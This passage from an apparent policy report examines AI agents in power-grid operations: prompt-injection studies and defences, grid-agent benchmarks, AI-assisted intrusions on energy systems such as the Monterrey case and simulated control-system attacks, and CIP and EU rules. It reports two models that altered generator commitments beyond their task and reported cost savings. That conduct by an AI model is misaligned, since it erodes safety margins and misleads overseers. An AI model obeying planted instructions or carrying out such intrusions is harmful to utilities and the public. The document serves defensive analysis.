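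Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found much higher success rates by using AI to write the attacks. For each of 100 scenarios, sixteen agents shared notes on what had worked and made up to 320 attempts between them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of seven models, withstood every attempt in 66 scenarios. The other six models did so in between 1 and 10. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models, so the results measure only the models' own resistance.

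They also deliberately chose harmless goals, because a model may refuse an obviously dangerous request after recognising the danger, even if it would have obeyed a planted instruction to do something innocuous. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking system's response makes the model record some health readings. At a utility, lowering a repair job's priority looks like routine office work, so a model's caution about dangerous acts would probably not protect the repair queue.

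The attackers in these tests could see how the agent responded, but someone filing outage reports would usually see very little. An attacker could still practice on another copy of the same commercial model, or even on a different model. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of the tasks, although the researchers developed the attacks separately for each agent. In the public competition, attacks that worked on the most robust models succeeded against other models 44% to 81% of the time.

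### What defences achieve

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, but how well this works depends on which model writes the attacks. Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 tries when three older Gemini models wrote them, but it resisted in 87% of scenarios when Argon itself wrote them. A supplier's test result therefore goes out of date when a better attacking model appears, even if the utility's system hasn't changed.

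Other defences sit outside the model, so planted text cannot change their rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls according to a policy. Without Progent, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in a messaging application and 19% in a banking one. With it, standard attacks succeeded an average of 4.2% of the time across three applications, and attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test covered only one fairly weak open-weight model, which anyone can download, and one style of adapted attack, so a more determined attacker might do better.

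A filter on what leaves the system can protect secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers typed directly to the model and tried to extract confidential text. With an output filter, no confidential text leaked in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model's own judgement eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. An output filter would be well suited to protecting the gate codes in the work orders, but it would not stop a false priority, which never leaves the utility.

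Kurakin and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Google's defences outside the model switched on. Their attack broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries against Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had resisted attack in only 1 of 100 scenarios without those defences. The results aren't directly comparable, because the smaller test used a weaker attacker, far fewer tries and different scenarios. The researchers conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone, and the other studies strongly support this.

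### Agents on simulated grids

An agent can also fail without being attacked. Agents in power engineering are still mostly academic prototypes, according to *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026). In a common design, the language model decides which studies to run and a conventional solver does the calculations. The agents in *GridMind* (2025) look for the cheapest generator settings that respect the grid's limits, and simulate the loss of each component in turn. Those in *Grid-Agent* (2025) clear overloads and voltage problems by switching lines or cutting demand. Several models succeeded in every scenario, but the smallest did much worse, perhaps because it almost never cut demand even when needed. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to propose which lines to open when a utility shuts off power to prevent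 wildfires. The model answers in a restricted format so that other software can check its proposals.

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task that still takes engineers a lot of manual work. A power-flow calculation works out the voltages and flows on a grid, but it may fail to find a solution when the grid is badly stressed. The models had at most ten steps to make the calculation solvable again by adjusting generator voltages, transformers and other voltage-support equipment. Each of the 46 cases per grid had a known solution. The table shows the share of cases that each of four of the seven models solved on an 89-bus test grid.

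| Model | One answer, no tools | One agent with a simulator | Three cooperating roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |

The simulator made most of the difference. One of its tools tried up to 12 possible moves and ranked them, so an agent could often succeed by taking the top suggestion. DeepSeek V3.2 often failed because it returned an empty answer where the software required a command in a fixed format. Mansutti and colleagues ran each case only once per set-up. Their definition of success left out voltage limits, so a grid counted as solved could still have had voltages that an operator would reject.

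Agents did worse when the simulator gave no feedback on what they had missed. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) asked them to find the 20 most dangerous pairs of simultaneous line outages on a 39-bus grid with 46 lines, but each agent could test only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. GPT-5.5, the best of four language models, found 30% of the worst 20 on average, but its results varied widely between versions of the grid. A simple rule that tested the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. Command-R found several severe cases but usually failed to submit its report. None of the four models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for adjusting generators.

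*Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) reports the same weakness on a simulated 200-bus grid. The researchers asked four models to find the most critical single-line outages. All four identified the outage that raised costs most, but one missed an outage that left the grid with no workable operating point, and all four missed a second outage of that kind. The researchers suspect that the agents didn't search far enough down the list of loaded lines, and that they put cost first because the request mentioned it first. They still call the results encouraging, but for an operator who has to meet the N-1 criterion, failing to report a dangerous outage is the most serious error.

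### Doing a different job from the one assigned

Konjicija and Peleš also tested the models by asking them to cut costs by adjusting generator output on a grid whose settings were already the cheapest available. Two models correctly reported that they could find no savings. The other two, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, changed which generators were running and reported savings of 37% and 35%.

Those savings existed because the test grid kept a lot of spare capacity running, which covers the sudden loss of a power station. On a real grid, an agent that made the same change would have reduced the safety margin while reporting a success, without any attacker or planted text.

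The researchers suggest giving the models clearer definitions of the two tasks. This would help when a model misinterprets a task, but it would not stop an agent that disregards the definition. Trashchenkov argues that telling agents not to open the answer key to their own test is no safeguard, because nothing forces them to obey. The commands in Konjicija and Peleš's system included one that turns generators on and off. Withholding that command for this task would have removed the most direct way to make the unwanted change, however the model interpreted the request.

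Planted text can mislead agents on grid tasks as well. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested agents on a simulated local network. The agents often checked the grid estimate against independent meters unprompted, but an injected note could still lead them to approve unsafe requests. It is not known how often this would happen on a working grid. Rafy's paper gives a rate of 84% for unsafe proposals under attack, but he chose that rate to test his checking software, so it doesn't measure any language model's behavior.

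### Why use agents at all?

Grid engineers have more questions than they have time to study. Solar and wind farms, batteries and large new loads change the conditions planners have to consider, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the grid does. The 46 lines in Mylonas and colleagues' test made 1,035 pairs, and a grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500. Conventional software can rank and simulate these cases, but someone still has to decide which to examine, interpret the failures and try again. Konjicija and Peleš argue that human decisions have become the main bottleneck now that parallel computing has sped up the calculations.

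Agents could take over some of that repetition. In Mansutti and colleagues' test, a single agent using GPT-5.6 Sol typically finished a case in about a minute and a half, at an average cost of 47 cents. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, also solved every case on the 89-bus grid, for about 10 cents each. An agent that accepts requests in ordinary language would also suit companies that, like ERCOT, are short of machine-learning skills. During storms, utilities run short of dispatchers, because thousands of reports can arrive in one night and a utility cannot hire staff for a single night.

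Utilities could get much of this benefit without giving agents write access to live systems. The grid studies all ran on simulated networks. A utility could give a planning agent a copy of its grid model, keep outside documents away from the agent and have an engineer rerun the final answer in the solver. The engineer would check only what the agent reported, so a rule-based search should also run to catch outages the agent missed.

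The outage agent is a harder case. It could save most of the labour by reading and sorting reports, and leave a dispatcher to approve each change of priority. But it would draft the most changes on the nights when dispatchers had the least time to read them, and a dispatcher who approves hundreds without reading them effectively gives the agent write access.

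## How much does AI help people who attack energy systems?

Cyberattacks have rarely caused blackouts. The two best-known cases happened in Ukraine, years before attackers could use today's language models. In December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of regional electricity distributors took over the operators' control software and opened circuit breakers. More than 200,000 customers lost power for hours, according to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*, and crews had to drive to substations and close breakers by hand. A year later, malware blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour by sending commands directly to a transmission substation's equipment in its own protocols.

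Both attacks took skilled people and long preparation. AI could matter by supplying some of that skill, or by shortening the preparation.

### Poland, December 2025

A more recent campaign hit Poland on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, describes destructive attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers disabled controllers in the substations that connect each site to the grid. Grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, which kept generating. Later analyses indicated that losing the output of all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day.

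Getting in did not take unusual skill. Every farm had a remote login open to the internet that required only a password, and many devices still had their default passwords. Some operators' computers had a different password, which the attackers tried and failed to guess, and those machines survived.

The first signs of intrusion at the large heat plant date from March 2025, nine months before the attack. Security software stopped the file-destroying malware on more than 100 machines by monitoring decoy files that no legitimate program should change.

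CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat. The attackers got in through a private mobile network of the kind companies use to connect remote equipment. Its settings let any device on the network contact any other. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use that route, and found that the same settings are common in Poland.

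### Why a physical effect is harder

An intruder with an administrator's account on an office network can do damage by deleting files. Grid equipment is harder to disrupt because industrial controllers repeatedly read their sensors, calculate new commands and send them out, so they may overwrite an intruder's change moments later. The same pump command can also have a name on one maker's controller and only a number on another's. An intruder has to find the few values that matter and keep them changed while relays and operators respond. Even then, the grid may keep running, because the N-1 margin is meant to cover the loss of any one major component.

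This helps explain why the attackers in Poland could ruin so many devices while interrupting so little power. Destroying a controller prevents the grid operator from monitoring a site, but the site may keep working. CERT Polska warned, however, that the attackers had enough access at the farms to put generation at risk.

### What AI agents can do in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far AI models can carry an attack through a simulated network without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, covers two networks. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network, and AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" includes industrial equipment, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*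 describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Corporate network completed | Industrial network completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
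| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None reported |

In April, Mythos Preview failed on the industrial network because it got stuck in the office computers that came before the industrial ones, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version got through a few weeks later.

The simulated networks are easier targets than a well-run utility because they are small and undefended, and the model starts with access and is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. However, AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens and expects that a higher limit would produce better results. The farms in Poland, with their default passwords, looked more like the simulated networks than like a well-defended company.

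AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more, so AISI can no longer measure the strongest models well.

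### What they can do with industrial equipment

Two academic experiments tested the industrial steps separately. One of them, *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), gave five models 81 tasks on digital substations, where protection and control devices communicate over a standard network. The models did well at reading configuration files and recorded traffic. They did much worse on 21 tasks that involved a live simulated device, because they often tried to change read-only values. With ready-made tools for substation protocols, GPT-5.1's success rate on the live tasks rose from 60% to 98%, and that of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, rose from 26% to 82%.

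The software around the model therefore supplied part of the missing skill, and someone only has to write such tools once. The Qwen result also shows a limit on what AI companies can prevent. They can refuse requests or close accounts on their own services, but they can't do this when people run a model on their own computers.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, went closer to physical effects. They connected four commercial controllers to simulations of four industrial processes and gave agents built on five language models a harmful goal. The agents could reach the controller over the network but had no map of its contents. Of 240 runs:

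- 98 ended before the agent obtained a single valid reading from the controller.
- 62 changed a value that the process used but could not keep up the intended effect.
- 75, or 31%, kept it up for long enough to count as a success.

The other five runs stopped in between. At least one run succeeded against each combination of controller and process. Among agents that had changed a relevant value, 64% of those with a fuller view of the process reached the goal, compared with 44% of those with a more limited view. Live process readings are therefore worth protecting even when access to them gives no control over the process.

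Both experiments left out the break-in and used simplified simulations of the processes the controllers ran. Zhou and colleagues also reset the equipment after each run, but an intruder who fails visibly at a working plant may not get another try.

### What the AI companies report

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it built a working attack on a hardened web browser and another on a hardened operating system.

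An outside evaluation was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may use "hardened" differently. Astra scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. For a utility, the evasion score is the more useful finding because it suggests that better skill at finding flaws has not brought better skill at hiding. OpenAI's examples are a browser and an operating system, which control rooms use, but they don't include relays or controllers.

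OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release on 3 September, with stronger protections against misuse. OpenAI limits advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past OpenAI's separate monitoring.

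Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public in April and gave it to selected companies to find flaws in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside reviewers, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as claimed.

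By 22 May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them, though Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing them had barely begun. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted again after nearly five months. Anthropic then claimed 26,153 findings, but its public ledger listed only 202 as fixed and its dashboard listed 421. Among flaws rated by both, Claude called 92% serious and the software's developers 51%. Garrity works for a company that sells data on software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own records. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models.

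These criticisms weaken the claims about how many serious flaws there are and how unusual the model is, but not the finding that matters most to utilities, which is that AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them.

### Old equipment and slow patching

Utilities are the last to get a fix. The developer first has to confirm the flaw and write a fix, which takes two weeks on average for the serious flaws in Anthropic's scan. The maker of the control equipment then has to add the fix to its own product and test it before the utility can install it. The trade magazine POWER reports that patching equipment in substations and power stations often requires a planned outage, help from the vendor and a regulator's approval, so the delay lasts months or years. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use AI to study the fix before utilities install it.

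Much of the software in energy control systems is decades old, and its designers rarely planned for hostile networks. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. POWER infers that ageing control systems probably contain more. That inference is reasonable, but nobody has published a comparable scan of those systems.

Overrating the severity of security flaws causes more problems for a utility than for a website. If the utility can shut down a substation only once a year, it has to choose which fixes to install that day, and a list that rates nearly every flaw "critical" is little help.

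The attack on the Polish farms shows that an available fix may not protect anyone. Some of the farms' controllers had a feature that checks whether new firmware is genuine, but it was switched off on all of them. The farms were also running firmware older than the release that fixed a known way to bypass the check. The attackers used a default account to load corrupted firmware.

### Intruders who have used AI

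The clearest documented case of AI used against OT involved a water utility rather than an electric one. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, examines a January 2026 intrusion at the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico. The still-unidentified intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies.

| | What happened in Monterrey |
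|---|---|
| The person | Chose to attack, directed the models and set Claude to explore the office network. Showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and had no earlier aim of reaching them |
| Claude | Wrote and repaired the attack tools, including a 17,000-line program. Recognised a server as a gateway to industrial equipment, judged it a valuable target, read the vendor's manuals and tried lists of likely passwords |
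| GPT | Sorted the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish |
| Result | Large thefts of data from the campaign's victims. The passwords failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the industrial network |

Claude identified the gateway within hours, which Dragos says takes considerably longer by hand. It used publicly known techniques throughout, and Dragos saw no new ability to attack industrial equipment. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits from advising that prevention alone is no longer enough. Its finding that the AI added speed but no new methods is more credible because it doesn't help sell that monitoring.

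There is much less evidence of AI use in the Polish case. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote one function in the malware used against the manufacturing company, because the function has an odd style and nonsensical comments. It seems meant to destroy files faster by overwriting only part of each one, but it was slower than overwriting them whole.

Broader statistics need more caution. POWER repeats a figure from CrowdStrike, a security vendor, that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in a year. Investigators often cannot tell from the evidence whether AI helped in an attack, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number. POWER also cites Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, which compares the fastest AI-assisted attacks, which take 25 minutes from entry to stolen data, with the average company, which takes days to notice an intruder. A fair comparison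 would set average attacks against average detection. The 25-minute figure also covers only data theft, and an attacker who can steal data is still far from being able to open a breaker.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities, and they have the source code, the network diagrams and permission to examine the systems. The early access programmes aim to give them a head start. But Glasswing's launch partners were large technology companies, so utilities benefit mainly when those companies fix products that utilities buy. Anthropic said in May that it would work with governments to add partners. The US Energy Department has its own programme, AI-FORTS. SecurityWeek's *DoE Publishes 5-Year Energy Security Plan* describes it as covering both defence against AI-enabled attacks and the security of AI that runs energy systems.

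One of its projects, C2E2 at Sandia National Laboratories, detects and locates threats to the grid. Its detector learns from both network activity and physical measurements. Preparing that data by hand took two months, and the detector was 85% accurate. The team then had a language model prepare the data from written descriptions of the equipment, its connections and its measurements. Training now takes a couple of hours, and accuracy has reached 95%.

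That is a large saving, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't show that an operator could use the tool. If it were wrong about 5% of normal readings and checked the grid every five minutes, it would raise about 14 false alarms a day. Sandia has not yet tested it with a utility. CESER (2026), the Energy Department office that funds the work, already describes it as enabling operators to secure the grid. It also lists the next research problem as the model's tendency to invent data, which could hide a real attack.

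In the cases described here, simpler defenses worked without depending on a patch arriving in time. A changed password saved computers at the Polish farms, decoy files stopped the malware at the heat plant, and the Monterrey gateway withstood a guessing attack.

### What to assume about an attacker

Security frameworks should no longer rely on attackers not understanding industrial systems. The Monterrey intruder knew little about operational technology but had a model that could recognise it. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches a similar conclusion about attackers in general. Obscure protocols and unlisted device addresses slow an AI agent down, but the agent worked them out in many of Zhou and colleagues' runs.

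It is prudent to assume that an intruder in the office network will start testing the boundary with OT within hours, so a team that reviews its logs once a week would find the attempt too late. Any device that outsiders can reach will probably face attacks on a newly published flaw before the next planned outage, so the utility needs another way to protect it until then, such as cutting off remote access. Cleaning up only part of an intrusion has also become riskier, because RAND saw one AI model save time and money by starting from what a different model had already broken into.

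The evidence does not show that a beginner with an AI agent can black out a region. No published test has run an agent against a defended utility, and more than two-thirds of the runs in *PLCBench* failed even though the agents had direct access to a controller. But AI could help well-funded groups that already understand grids attack more sites at once, by taking over much of the routine work that limits them.

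These assumptions will age quickly. If the length of task that models can handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow almost sixfold in a year. AISI warns that its trend is not a prediction, but a utility that updates its assumptions about attackers only every three years, on an ordinary audit schedule, would be planning against models that nobody uses any more. It would be better to revisit them after a major model release than on a fixed schedule.

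## What do existing rules already require?

None of the CIP standards mentions AI, but a utility that brings a language model into its control room still has to comply with them, because they apply to computers based on what the computers could do to the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves the standards for the United States, describes them as results-based, meaning that each company chooses its own technology and method for meeting them. How far the standards cover an AI system therefore depends on its connections and on how its owner classifies it.

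### The 15-minute test

Under CIP-002, a company first identifies which of its computers matter to the bulk electric system, broadly the grid at 100 kilovolts and above and the larger generators connected to it. A device counts if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the system needs to run reliably. A company can't exclude a device just because it has a backup.

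The company then rates these systems as high, medium or low impact. The main control centres of large grid operators are high impact. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation for a generator operator is medium impact. Most of the rest are low impact and have far fewer requirements.

The 15-minute limit separates real-time control from planning. A forecast that leaves too few power stations switched on tomorrow can cause a shortage, but not within 15 minutes. FERC calls categorisation "the foundation of the Reliability Standards" (quoted in Beard, 2025, *FERC emphasizes cyber impact rating compliance*), since a company that rates a system too low may never apply the controls it needs.

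### Two AI systems under the CIP standards

Suppose a utility has two AI systems. One is a forecasting tool on the office network. It reads weather data and past demand and shows its results to staff on a web page. The other is an agent inside the control network. It reads alarms and equipment notes and can change settings in the energy management system (EMS). The agent's supplier hosts the model it runs on.

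| Standard | Forecasting tool outside the control network | Agent with access inside it |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002, categorising systems | Not covered while staff only read the forecast | High impact at a large control centre |
| CIP-004, people and access | Applies only if the tool holds protected information | Staff need training, background checks and approval. The agent's own status is unclear |
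| CIP-005, network perimeter | Does not apply | The utility must justify and restrict the connection to the hosted model |
| CIP-007, system security | Does not apply | Covers patches, malware protection and logs on the utility's machines |
| CIP-010, configuration baselines | Does not apply | Covers the installed software, but may miss a change of model |
| CIP-011, protected information | Applies if staff load network diagrams or similar material | Covers sensitive details the agent sends to its supplier |
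| CIP-013, supply chain | Does not apply | The utility must assess the supplier's security when it buys the system |

The same forecasting tool would be hard to keep out of scope if the utility later fed its forecasts directly into the program that dispatches generators every few minutes. One bad value could then move generators well within the time limit.

The tool can do harm even without that connection. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, false temperature data caused power cuts on most test days, and the attacker needed no access to a computer that the CIP standards would cover. NERC's operating standards require the utility to balance supply and demand regardless of what went wrong, but the CIP standards don't require anyone to show that the forecast can withstand tampering.

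The agent faces many more rules, but drafters wrote some of them for human users. CIP-005 requires a person who connects remotely to go through an intermediate computer and use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code. NERC's definition of this kind of access excludes exchanges between programs, so an agent's automated connection could avoid both steps. The utility must still permit the traffic and give a reason for it, but that doesn't help against prompt injection. An instruction planted in an alarm note arrives through a permitted connection and contains nothing that malware scanners look for.

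Hosting is a bigger obstacle. If the supplier's model counts as part of a high-impact system, the data centre that runs it may have to meet the physical and personnel rules for a control centre, and few cloud companies could show that theirs do. NERC is working on this through a project on cloud services, which now has high priority and took informal comments until 21 August, according to *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026), a NERC presentation. *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (Morgan Lewis, 2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the proposed "100-series", a more flexible set of CIP standards that would run alongside the existing ones. Until NERC finishes, a utility that wants an agent inside the perimeter will find it simplest to run the model on its own servers.

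### What federal auditors found in 2026

Each year FERC staff publish general lessons from confidential CIP audits. One of the three lessons in the October 2026 edition, *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*, is about AI tools. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on the standards, auditors found these tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by CIP. Companies generally had them under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. FERC calls them "super intelligence" tools, but according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, its examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

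Staff linked the finding to three requirements of CIP-004-7. R4 covers approving and reviewing access to systems, R5 covers removing access, and R6 applies similar controls to protected information, such as a diagram of how a control centre's computers connect.

Suppose an engineer has approval to open such a diagram and uses an assistant that can search every file she can open. R6 concerns steps that give an individual the means to obtain and use protected information, and the assistant isn't an individual. One company could treat the assistant as covered by the engineer's approval. Another could require separate approval because the text goes to a supplier's servers. Both readings are defensible, which may explain some of the variation the auditors saw. *Grid Transformation*, from Texas RE, which monitors compliance in Texas, suggests that companies reassess how they identify and protect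 such information whenever they adopt an emerging technology.

The AI finding is limited. Staff did not publish company names, and their examples are general-purpose assistants rather than agents that operate equipment. The lessons also add no new duties. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) carried a notice that it gave staff's views and did not bind the Commission, and Ampyx Cyber notes that the 2026 report creates no new standard.

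Another of the 2026 lessons may matter more for AI, although FERC did not make the connection. In two cases, an unregistered parent company or a shared contractor controlled generation for several generator operators from one control centre. The combined generation met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its own systems low impact.

AI services could produce the same pattern. If ten owners of solar and battery sites, with 200 megawatts each, let the same hosted service set their output, that service controls 2,000 megawatts. This exceeds the 1,500-megawatt threshold, even though each owner is correct that its own 200 megawatts does not. Companies had already received a similar warning. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) lists the need to consider small distributed generators when rating control centres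 among the previous year's lessons.

FERC approved CIP-002-8 in March 2026. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, the standard includes an updated definition of a control centre. NERC's long-standing definition refers to facilities that host operating personnel, so an automated service with no operators might not count as a control centre.

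### When the supplier changes the model

A utility approves an AI tool based on how it behaves at the time of review. CIP-010 is meant to keep such reviews up to date. For high- and medium-impact systems, the utility must record a baseline of the operating system or firmware, purchased and open-source software, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Before changing any of these, it must identify which security controls the change could affect and approve the change. For high-impact systems, staff must also test changes first and check for unrecorded changes at least every 35 days.

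A supplier can change a hosted model without triggering any of this:

1. The utility's program sends requests to the supplier, as it did on the day of approval.
2. The supplier starts answering them with a new model under the same product name.
3. The software, ports and patches on the utility's machines still match the baseline, so the 35-day check finds nothing.
4. Nobody at the utility opens a change request.
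5. An operator who asks about a familiar alarm gets a different recommendation.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes other changes that can bypass the process. A supplier may switch on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, or an employee may connect an approved tool to a new data source. The consultancy's later article adds changes to an agent's permissions, which can give a read-only assistant write access, and changes to when a person must approve an action. CIP-004 requires companies to review users' privileges, but only once every 15 months.

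The gap is smaller when the utility runs the model itself, because replacing the model means installing new software. For hosted models, CIP-013 does little to close the gap. It requires buyers to plan for suppliers' security incidents, known vulnerabilities and tampered software, but not for a working product whose answers have changed.

Ampyx Cyber, which sells compliance advice, acknowledges in its article that the link between the audit findings and AI change control is its own analysis. Readers can easily check the argument, though, because the baseline items are public and don't include a hosted model.

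The consultancy recommends that utilities ask, before each change, whether it expands what the tool can monitor, recommend or execute, and reassess the system's CIP-002 rating if it does. It also recommends that they record the model's identifier and version date, and write contracts that require suppliers to give notice of new features. With that notice, a utility would at least know when to retest. Refusing all updates would also be risky, because a new version may fix a security flaw.

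### Equipment outside the stricter rules

These questions don't arise for much of the grid's equipment. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the standards still suit the risks, found that most of the OT behind generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the medium- and high-impact categories. It recommends requiring multi-factor authentication more widely, improving basic security at all sites and protecting control data that crosses public telecommunications networks.

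AI has a minor place in the review. Buchanan lists it among the emerging risks that NERC set out to examine, but none of the recommendations in his presentation mentions AI. Attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 34 risks in the industry survey behind the review. That ranking deserves little weight because the answers were close together and NERC ran the survey in July 2025, before most of the agents and attack tests described in earlier sections existed. Unregistered third-party operators ranked 21st, yet FERC's auditors found them controlling generation the following year.

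Some of the recommendations would still help against attackers who use AI, since most of those attackers need a way in. FERC (2026) also approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the rules for low-impact systems by adding password protection for remote users and requiring companies to detect intrusions. Attackers used default passwords to get into the Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, and many similar North American sites would be low impact or outside the CIP standards.

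Most local distribution networks are also outside them. In the United States, state commissions regulate many of the companies that own these networks, though usually not cooperatives or city-owned utilities. When a utility asks to recover the cost of an AI system from customers, the commission can question that cost and attach conditions. Arizona's commission has opened an inquiry into utilities' use of AI, but this does not itself impose safeguards. In 2024, the national association of state commissions published cybersecurity baselines for distribution networks, which states can choose to adopt.

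The voltage controllers and restart plans that researchers attacked in simulation are part of these local networks. The US rules therefore require the least in one of the places where automated control by AI may arrive soonest.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The EU has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

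Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data and make human oversight possible. The provider must also make the system suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, including data poisoning and adversarial inputs. The deployer, in this case the utility, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

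How the Act applies depends on what counts as a safety component. Its definition includes any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The preamble is narrower for infrastructure, covering only systems that directly protect equipment or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives a system that monitors water pressure as one example and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

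Under that interpretation, a model that warns staff when a transformer is close to exploding is probably high-risk. A day-ahead demand forecast probably isn't, because it helps the grid operate but doesn't directly protect anything. A detector for false data injection may fall under the cybersecurity exclusion, even though operators could rely on it to keep false data about the grid from reaching the control room.

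The agent with write access is the hardest case to classify. Changing EMS settings is part of running the grid, so the agent doesn't fit the preamble's description well, but the definition covers it because its failure could endanger people. A utility would be wise to treat it as high-risk.

The Act goes further than CIP-010 on updates. A provider has to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, meaning a change that wasn't planned and documented in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For energy systems, the provider usually carries out the assessment itself, so the utility still depends on the provider's judgement of which updates are substantial.

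Two other EU laws apply whether or not a system uses AI. The NIS2 directive requires energy companies to manage risks to the computer systems they use for their operations, including risks from suppliers. Companies must give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. NIS2 has no 15-minute test, so it covers the office forecasting tool that the CIP standards leave out, but it is much less specific than those standards about how the company must protect the tool. National governments have also been slow to turn the directive into law.

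The electricity network code on cybersecurity, which took effect in 2024, covers cross-border electricity flows. It requires stronger controls at companies whose failure could do the most damage. It organises risk assessment in three-year cycles, which is slow compared with how quickly attackers' AI models improve.

### Britain, Australia and China

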